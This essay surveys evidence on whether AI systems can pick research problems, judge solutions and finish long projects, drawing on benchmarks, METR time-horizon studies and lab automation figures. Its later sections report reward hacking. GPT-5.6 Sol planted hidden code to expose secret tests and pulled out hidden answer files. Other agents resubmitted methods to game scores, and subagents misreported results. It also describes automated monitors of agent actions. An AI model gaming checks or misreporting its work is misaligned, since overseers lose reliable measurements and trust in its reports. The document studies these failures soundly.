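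This dependence on Lenat's rules also appeared to halt AM's progress. Seven years later, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown wrote that AM was apparently limited ultimately by its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. The rules that guided its work on sets were less helpful once it moved on to numbers. To address this, Lenat built EURISKO, a successor that could also explore heuristics themselves. Lenat (1983) reported results in eight areas, including number theory, the design of naval fleets and three-dimensional computer chips.

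Lenat and Brown later attributed much of AM's success to the way it represented concepts. Each concept was a short program in LISP, a programming language with roots in mathematics, so a small random change to one often produced another meaningful mathematical concept. In other fields, people had to design a representation with the same property. Critics noted that Lenat's dissertation had credited the heuristics instead, and that nobody had established which explanation was right. If the representation accounted for most of AM's success, Lenat had made a large part of the selection himself when he chose the language.

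In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat gave another reason why this kind of discovery suited mathematics, programming and games. In these fields, a program can run its experiments entirely inside the computer and get the result of each one. Lenat thought a program could also propose experiments in molecular biology, but the technology of the time could not carry them out automatically, so the program would never get the results needed to tell good proposals from bad ones.

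### Research ideas before and after the work

Language models can suggest questions in almost any field, but untested suggestions are easy to overrate. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared ideas from a language model with ideas from researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language. The organisers chose the seven topics that the ideas covered. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system looked up earlier papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Expert reviewers, who did not know where each idea came from, judged the system's ideas significantly more novel than the researchers'.

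In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same three researchers (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ideas worked. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from a topic they preferred. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The recruits could change details such as the choice of dataset but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and then wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

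| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after the work | AI ideas, before and after the work |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 and 4.90 | 5.78 and 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 and 4.48 | 5.65 and 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 and 4.78 | 6.00 and 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 and 3.97 | 5.38 and 3.41 |

The AI ideas had led on all four measures but now trailed on all four. With only 43 projects, the final difference could be due to chance. But the AI ideas' scores had fallen further, and that difference was statistically significant on every measure. The better-supported conclusion is therefore that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas in advance, putting the chance of success in the formula too high.

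Reviewers were also poor at predicting which individual ideas would do well. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between the scores given before and after the ideas were carried out, and the correlation for the excitement scores of AI ideas was moderately negative. In 2024, someone using such a system to fill a research agenda would have had very little basis for choosing among its suggestions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, but the difficulty of judging an untried idea applies to newer models as well.

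### Trying many methods in place of choosing well

When an idea is easy to try and its result is easy to measure, a system can test it instead of predicting how it will turn out. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (giving way to a user's false belief). People chose the failures and the benchmarks that measured them, and the agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, chose the methods.

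Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of the literature and the results so far, ranked a few possible methods, wrote up the top-ranked one and trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model and posted the result to all five agents. For each of the ten failures, the model trained with the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

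For comparison, 28 researchers experienced in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each result, while the researchers could submit an idea only once. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the maximum of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

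In another part of the study, Chen and colleagues started 30 further runs from a researcher's idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so human advice on where to begin had no measurable benefit, at least where agents could read the same literature and abandon a bad start within an hour.

The agents succeeded without unusual ideas. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on earlier published work. Runs that covered a wider range of ideas did not do better. The agents cheated in 2.4 percent of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The study came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme and used the company's model, but the researchers have published their code so that others can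 repeat it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much an agent gets out of each experiment, which matters more when each experiment takes a lot of computing. It has eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The model under test decided which experiments to run, and a fixed second model wrote and ran the code, so programming skill should not have affected the comparison much. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one chip. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model had a "compute multiplier" of 2.

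Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 against the best of at least two experts on each task, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that, but the quality of the final results kept doubling every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. This difference is a reason for caution about any threshold that appears in only one measure of progress.

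Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most adjusted or combined known techniques, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not have needed invention.

In a harder version of four tasks, the researchers did not tell the model how they would score its work. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had also known the scoring rule, so the models might do better in a comparison with experts who did not. Still, a drop is what one would expect, because without the rule the model had to decide what would count as progress as well as how to make it.

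### Choosing the question

*TasteVal* fixes the problem in advance, and Jaffe and Sherburn say that it does not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) instead had six models each read seven NLP papers published in August and September 2026 and propose five small experiments inspired by each paper. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team. Before any experiments were run, the agents forecast the results and ranked each paper's five proposals. Other agents then attempted every experiment, including the lowest-ranked, so Kanke could see what a different choice would have produced.

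The agents proposed 415 experiments. Three AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. About 5 percent of all completed experiments opened a new direction, while 66 percent built on the paper and 24 percent checked one of its claims. For one paper, the four larger models all listed the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or as a team.

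The agents were worse at choosing among their own ideas than at producing them. Their top choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment they had written down first. The auditors were language models, including two of the six under test, and human experts might have valued different experiments.

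*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger set of choices. The researchers collected the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, and agents based on six models read from it and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The researchers then measured how many of the ideas in papers from 2026 also appeared in the proposals. Human papers do not match one another closely either, so they used the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human level. The proposals reached 18 percent of that level on average. Producing up to 17 times as many proposals raised the score slightly, but it levelled off far below the human level.

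Zhong and colleagues tested whether proposals that match no human paper are good ideas that everyone else has missed. They asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which was which. The unmatched proposals got the worst ratings, so most of them were probably weak. But expert reviewers can overlook an unfashionable idea, and nobody carried out the proposals to check.

The proposals matched human papers much more often on the problem and the reason for studying it than on the proposed approach or research plan. Chen and colleagues' agents, by contrast, were good at finding methods, probably because they could try a method and see its score within the hour, whereas the agents in *IdeaTaste* had to settle on an approach without running anything. Lenat's point about molecular biology applies here too. A system that can test its choices quickly doesn't need to be very good at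 making them in advance, but choices about a large clinical trial or a new particle accelerator can't be tested quickly.

### Disagreement about what makes a good choice

In other tests, models judge research directions that others have proposed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, and most models did little better than guessing. The estimate for a human researcher was 77 percent.

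The human figure depends heavily on how Baig and colleagues selected the pairs. When experts first scored the proposals, their preferences agreed 53 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent after the experts had discussed the proposals in pairs and the researchers had kept only the judgments that the experts felt strongly about, and to 77 percent once the researchers also required a clear gap between the scores. Careful people tend to agree on the 92 pairs that remain, so a model's score on them is weak evidence of how well it would make more contentious choices. With so few pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about 10 percentage points.

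*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested how often models agree with scientists about what to work on next. Each of 80 questions described a project from a recent paper and offered two next steps, one that the paper's authors had recommended and one from a similar paper. The order of the options can influence a model, so the researchers asked every question in both orders and counted a match only if the model picked the authors' option both times. Random answers would match on 25 percent of the questions. The eight models matched on 45 to 67.5 percent.

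In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' option in 61 percent of their answers. They saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would have scored 50 percent and their result is not comparable with the models'. Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors' choice as correct and are more interested in the cases where models consistently disagreed with it, many of which several models shared. If many laboratories relied on similar models to choose their next project, they might all neglect the same directions.

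The later success of a piece of research is another possible measure of its quality. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) scores papers in six disciplines, from physics to finance, with an index of innovativeness built largely from publication data, and compares models' judgments with those scores. Trehan and Chopra object that citation counts and similar measures reflect an author's fame, a journal's prestige and professional networks more than the quality of the research. Such figures also take years to accumulate, and by then a model may have learned the answers in training.

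### The choice of goals

In all these experiments, people chose the goal. Kanke's agents had the most freedom, but they still had to do new research inspired by a given NLP paper. A test of choosing goals would be hard to design, because any test needs a standard of success, and whoever sets the standard has already made much of the choice. Researchers could measure how closely a system's priorities match those of a particular group, much as Baig and colleagues did with safety researchers, but that would not show that the group's priorities are right.

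Leaving the goal to people also limits what the systems can find. Chen and colleagues point out that some alignment failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to seem worth measuring. Their agents would have no score to improve for such a failure, however serious it became. They suggest training a model to predict the failures of each new generation of AI systems from what researchers knew about the previous one. Developers could test the model on past generations, whose failures are already known, before relying on it. The model would choose which failures to investigate, but people would already have set the goal of preventing failures.

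AI companies do not appear to have delegated this choice to AI in their own research either. Kanke cites an assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies, in which METR found no sign that the companies depended on agents to decide what to research or how to spend the budget.

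## Tests of judging a solution and carrying it through

Even if people keep choosing the problems, AI systems could take over deciding which results are good enough and carrying long projects through to the end. Most experiments on these two abilities involve software or AI research, and the outcomes depend heavily on how the researchers score the work.

### Why a weak checker limits a strong solver

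Suppose a system produces 100 candidate solutions to a problem, 10 of them right, and a checker decides which to accept. The checker accepts 95 percent of the right solutions and 10 percent of the wrong ones. On average it accepts 9.5 right solutions and 9 wrong ones, so only 51 percent of the solutions it accepts are right. Accepting every right solution would raise this only to 53 percent. Still accepting 95 percent of the right solutions but only 1 percent of the wrong ones would raise it to 91 percent.

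In general, let *r* be the share of candidates that are right, *t* the share of right ones that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of accepted solutions that are right is then

*rt*/(*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

With *t* at 95 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Right solutions per 100 candidates | Accepted pile right if *f* is 10% | Accepted pile right if *f* is 1% |
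|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 51% | 91% |
| 1 | 9% | 49% |

A weak checker is good enough for easy problems, where half the candidate solutions are right. On hard problems, even the better checker accepts about as many wrong solutions as right ones. A faster solver doesn't help, because with ten times as many candidates of the same quality, about half the accepted solutions would still be wrong.

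If a person needs an hour to examine a solution, finding the 10 right ones without a checker takes 100 hours, or 10 hours each. The first checker reduces this to about two hours per right solution, and the second to about 1.1. If the person can accept everything the second checker approves without examining it, their time falls to zero, but about one accepted solution in twelve would be wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so someone still has to set the standard that satisficing requires.

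Adding a second checker can help as much as improving the first. If two checkers each accept 10 percent of wrong solutions (an *f* of 10 percent) and make their mistakes independently, only 1 percent of wrong solutions get past both. But if they miss the same flaws, the second adds nothing. This can happen when one language model reviews another's work, because models trained on similar text may miss the same flaws.

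### Fields with cheap checks and fields without

Formal mathematics has an almost perfect checker in Lean, the proof language that AlphaProof used. The main remaining risk is that someone mistranslated the problem into Lean. A system can make thousands of failed attempts without anyone having to review them. Automatic checks also make training easier. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, explains that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

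A stopwatch is a less reliable checker than Lean because its readings vary by chance. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a language model, a task that volunteers had been working on since 2024. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each further 1 percent, and two of the most active volunteers said that most of their time had gone into ideas that failed. Judging solutions can therefore take much of the work even when the goal is a single number.

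In many other fields, solutions can't be judged with a proof checker or a stopwatch. A client may not know whether a building suits them until they have lived in it, and researchers can disagree for years about whether a result was important. Experienced people usually judge the solutions in these fields, and their time is expensive.

### Code that passes its tests

Software lies between these extremes. Programmers write tests that run automatically, but a test covers only what somebody thought of testing.

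METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the maintainers' own tests 38 percent of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none could go into the projects without further work.

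Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of them usable, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do such a task from scratch. So even when the agent's code passed, a maintainer using it would finish at most three times as fast, not counting the time needed to read the code and find its faults. The estimate is rough, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

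In March 2026, METR (2026) repeated the comparison with actual maintainers, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that users had reported in 12 open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes), most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among the maintainers.

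To measure that inconsistency, METR also submitted 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34 percent became a score of 50. On this scale the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. If experts reject almost a third of the work that the same projects once accepted, no system could agree with all of them, and a system that takes over the judging has to choose whose standard to apply.

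The maintainers' scores also rose by 9.6 points a year less than the test scores. If that continued, test scores would increasingly overstate usefulness. The evidence for this slower rise is weak, though, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when METR counts only models that were the best of their time. Claude Opus 4 won hardly more acceptances than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, it produced working solutions that the maintainers rejected only for poor code quality.

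METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about a year old. A later test had a stricter standard from the start. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a post by a software vendor, the AI company Cognition recruited more than 20 maintainers to write the criteria for accepting a change. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the hardest group of tasks, 13.4 percent. METR's tasks were mostly small repairs, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

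### Tests that misjudge the answers

A test can also fail a correct solution. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and engineers screened every problem to remove unfair ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of the problems.

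Most of the flawed problems were of two kinds:

- In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One description asks for a diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about the kind of data it uses. The tests load a function called `get_annotation` that the description never mentions. A correct solution that gives its function another name fails.
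- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One problem came from a change that repaired three faults, and the description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are flawed. If nobody could pass them fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent. The leading score at the time was 80.9 percent, so researchers would have learned little about programming ability from further progress on the benchmark.

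Some models passed these problems anyway, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required an option that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some of them. The benchmark thus rejected correct solutions and rewarded memorization. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

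METR's study found far fewer wrongly failed solutions than OpenAI did. Its maintainers looked at failed submissions for 27 problems and would have accepted a solution to only one. The two results are compatible because OpenAI selected problems that a good model kept failing, where bad tests are most likely to turn up, and METR's maintainers could reject a working solution because it was badly written.

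OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 tasks are broken. A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score about 70 percent, so the leading score must have included passes on broken tasks. Some of these passes may have been undeserved, because the engineers found that the tests for 9.4 percent of the tasks checked too little to rule out incomplete solutions.

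AI agents did much of the second audit. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, and agents then ran the tests, read the surrounding code and studied why models had failed. A researcher made the final decision on each task and marked 200 as broken. A separate group of engineers, five to a task, marked 249. OpenAI thinks such flaws are now easier to find because models can inspect so much material. AI systems helped to judge the checker itself, but people had defined what counted as broken, and the engineers found faults that the agents' review had missed.

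### Research papers that the experts rejected

Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt that AGI is a milestone, helped to test agents on work that has no automatic check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called "shadow evaluation". The team took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tabular data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage and further money for experiments. They could not look up the answers because nobody had published them. For each question, one of the original researchers then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

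The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1. They objected to badly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and writing so dense that they struggled to tell what mattered.

The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to patch a fault in the software running the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before seeing any results, nine of eleven colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix. The reviewers also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to their own.

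The agents went wrong in deciding what the results meant and what to do next. The agent working on tables tried six approaches in its first 14 hours, mostly on small or artificial data, and dropped them all. It concluded that no method of that kind could work, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". It spent the remaining 100-plus hours supporting this conclusion. The other agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

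The agents also had a checker, a second copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form. It accepted no draft in fifteen rounds, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. But it listed serious faults among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding qualifications instead of starting again. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, soon after another rejection. It stopped without meeting its own standard, whereas people who stop searching early have usually found something good enough.

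Kirgis and colleagues also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. They had evidence that *f* in the formula above was low, but none about *t*. If the reviewer could also recognise good papers, developers could use it to train better research agents, much as they use automatic tests to train better coding agents. To find out, researchers would have to give it good and bad papers on the same question.

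The researchers repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol to check that the results did not depend on one model. GPT-5.6 Sol found and used real data where Claude had relied mainly on artificial data, but otherwise it failed in similar ways. Claude had spent too little, leaving more than half of its $3,000 unused, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent too quickly, using nearly all its money in just over two days and leaving little for writing the paper.

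Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers. Both could have made them harsher, although the faults they describe are not matters of taste. The researchers disclose that several of them doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest models, and they required the agents to submit a paper, so an agent with nothing to report could not say so. The result is good evidence that being able to do the engineering does not guarantee sound research judgment, but it does not show how long that gap will last.

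### How errors compound

A paper or a program requires many steps, and a system that usually gets each one right can still often fail at the whole task. If a job has ten necessary steps and the system gets each right 93 percent of the time, it completes the job about 48 percent of the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48).

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing ten steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
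|---|---|---|
| 93% | 48% | about 10 |
| 98% | 82% | about 34 |
| 99% | 90% | about 69 |

Between the last two rows, the error rate halves from 2 percent to 1 percent, and the number of steps doubles. If developers could keep halving the error rate at regular intervals, the length of the jobs their systems complete would grow exponentially. This is one way a slow improvement in ability could produce a rapid rise in usefulness without a jump.

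Catching and repairing one's own mistakes has the same effect as making fewer of them. A system with an error rate of 7 percent per step would lower that rate to 2 percent by noticing and repairing five out of every seven mistakes. Judging and implementing are therefore hard to separate on a long job. Kirgis and colleagues observed five cases in which an agent given part of the task invented or misreported results. The main agent caught the error each time because it had instructions to check.

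The simple calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the job. Real errors may come in clusters, and some do no harm. The calculation mainly shows that a user can't judge a system's performance on long jobs from its performance on short ones without knowing how often it recovers from errors.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures this more directly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

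1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, six times each.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time that people needed.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50 percent. The 80% horizon is the time at which it passes through 80 percent.

A horizon of two hours means that METR expects the agent to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. That person is skilled but new to the project, so an experienced employee might do the same work faster. The agent is also often several times faster than a person, so it doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

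Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

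The 80% horizon of recent models is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. If an agent ran the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of work, it would be only about three times shorter. The larger gap suggests that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty for an agent. METR found this with GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was a little over two hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

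A 50% horizon is more useful when a reliable automatic test can check the results. The user can then discard failed attempts and run the agent again, although this won't help with tasks it always fails. Otherwise, a person has to find out which half of the results are wrong. Even at the 80% horizon, one result in five is wrong, and a user who must inspect all five to find it may save little time. A user who could tell in advance which tasks the agent always gets right could hand those over without checking the results, but predicting this also takes judgment.

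The estimates for the best models are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The method needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, but only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took people 16 hours or more. METR therefore regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable.

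The tasks also come with a clear description and an automatic test, so people have already chosen the problem and set the standard for solving it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* warns that readers can overinterpret even the 80% figures for this reason. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons in real work than forecasters derive from METR's chart. A time horizon is still informative about implementation, since an agent that could not keep working toward a goal for hours would fail even clean tasks.

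### A model that cheated

GPT-5.6 Sol's test results depended more on the scoring rule than on the model's ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested the model on its usual tasks and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, the model's early submissions included hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

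METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The figures differ so much because the model cheated on several of the longest tasks, and METR has few of those. Counting these attempts as failures may underrate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Leaving them out removes most of the evidence about long tasks. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for breaking into the test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and judged from other evidence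 that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

In the illustration with 100 candidates, the wrong solutions were ordinary mistakes, and a fixed share of them, *f*, passed the checker. A system that cheats by looking for weaknesses in the checker produces wrong solutions designed to pass, so *f* can rise as the system becomes more capable. Models before GPT-5.6 Sol also did this. Metavert reports that METR reviewed earlier models' successful attempts at tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 percent of them illegitimate.

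Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating in their experiment, and their agents gave up attractive claims when the data did not support them. Those agents were judged by a reviewer who read the whole paper, not by a hidden test with a single right answer. Two studies with different tasks can't establish that this difference was the reason, but they suggest that a model's honesty in one setting is a poor guide to its honesty in another.

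### METR's update of November 2026

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, down from four months in the earlier chart.

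The models did much worse when the work called for judgment. In one task, according to Newsroom America, they had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. This task involves all three jobs, because the designer must decide what is worth measuring, work out whether a test measures it, and build the test. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

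## Records from laboratories, firms and individual projects

The experiments described so far used tasks that researchers had designed for measurement. Companies also keep records of ordinary work, which people wanted done for its own sake. These records often show who chose a problem, who judged the result and who did the work in between.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on their own research. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records of a software company that set out to double its output with AI.

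| Work | Who chose the problem | Who judged the result | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that Claude "leads" at Anthropic | People, in a high-level request | People, who supervise and approve it | Mostly Claude |
| OpenAI's "research intern" | People | People | AI agents, often with human help on longer tasks |
| The software company | No record for each change; management set the overall target | People for 68 percent of changes and AI reviewers for 84 percent, with some overlap | Developers, mostly through AI by the end |

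At both AI companies, people still choose most of the problems, but they are checking less of the work, mainly because AI produces more than they have time to look at.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. It took the six-level scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks that make up the work of a leading AI company. (O\*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs.) The tasks fall into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them.

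| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Helps occasionally, for instance by looking something up | Work as they did before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly direct the work and review all of it |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and put the parts together |
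| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records to find out how much of its work had reached each level, with its own models making the ratings. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5.

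At level 4 a person still makes the request and approves the output, so the 26 percent mainly measures implementation. At level 5, as Mint describes it, an AI system would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. That would cover all three jobs in the usefulness argument, but none of the work Anthropic measured has reached level 5.

The "deciding" group of tasks complicates this reading. If Claude drafted a plan for the next month's experiments and a researcher approved it with few changes, Claude would have led the task and done much of the problem selection. A single percentage for all six groups doesn't measure how often this happens.

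The effect on speed probably comes more from level 3 than from level 4. If the percentages refer to the time the work used to take, and the 26 percent that Claude leads now took no human time, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. If people also did the 64 percent at level 3 twice as fast, the job would go about 2.4 times as fast. The doubling is an invented figure, but it illustrates how AI could speed up research considerably while people still direct most of it closely.

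The share could also rise without Claude taking over anything that people used to do. If people kept doing 100 units of work and agents added 35 units that nobody would otherwise have done, the agents would lead 26 percent of the total. The value of that extra work might vary widely.

Having Claude models rate Claude's work is an obvious weakness. If the models gave a 4 to one in ten tasks that deserved a 3, the true share at level 4 would be about 19 percent. But a constant bias would have inflated the February figure too, so it could not easily explain the whole rise. Epoch AI calls even its own ratings on this scale "quite subjective".

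The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code, and that the company described this as a case of Amdahl's law.

Safety checks have gone further in the same direction. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, far more than people could watch. A monitoring program checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another program flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. These programs check for dangerous behaviour, not poor research, but people have still had to set the standard in advance and let software apply it.

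### OpenAI's research intern

By its own measurements, OpenAI reached its goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

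This definition leaves problem selection to people, as OpenAI states directly. People set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In the summer, they paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment, after a security incident.

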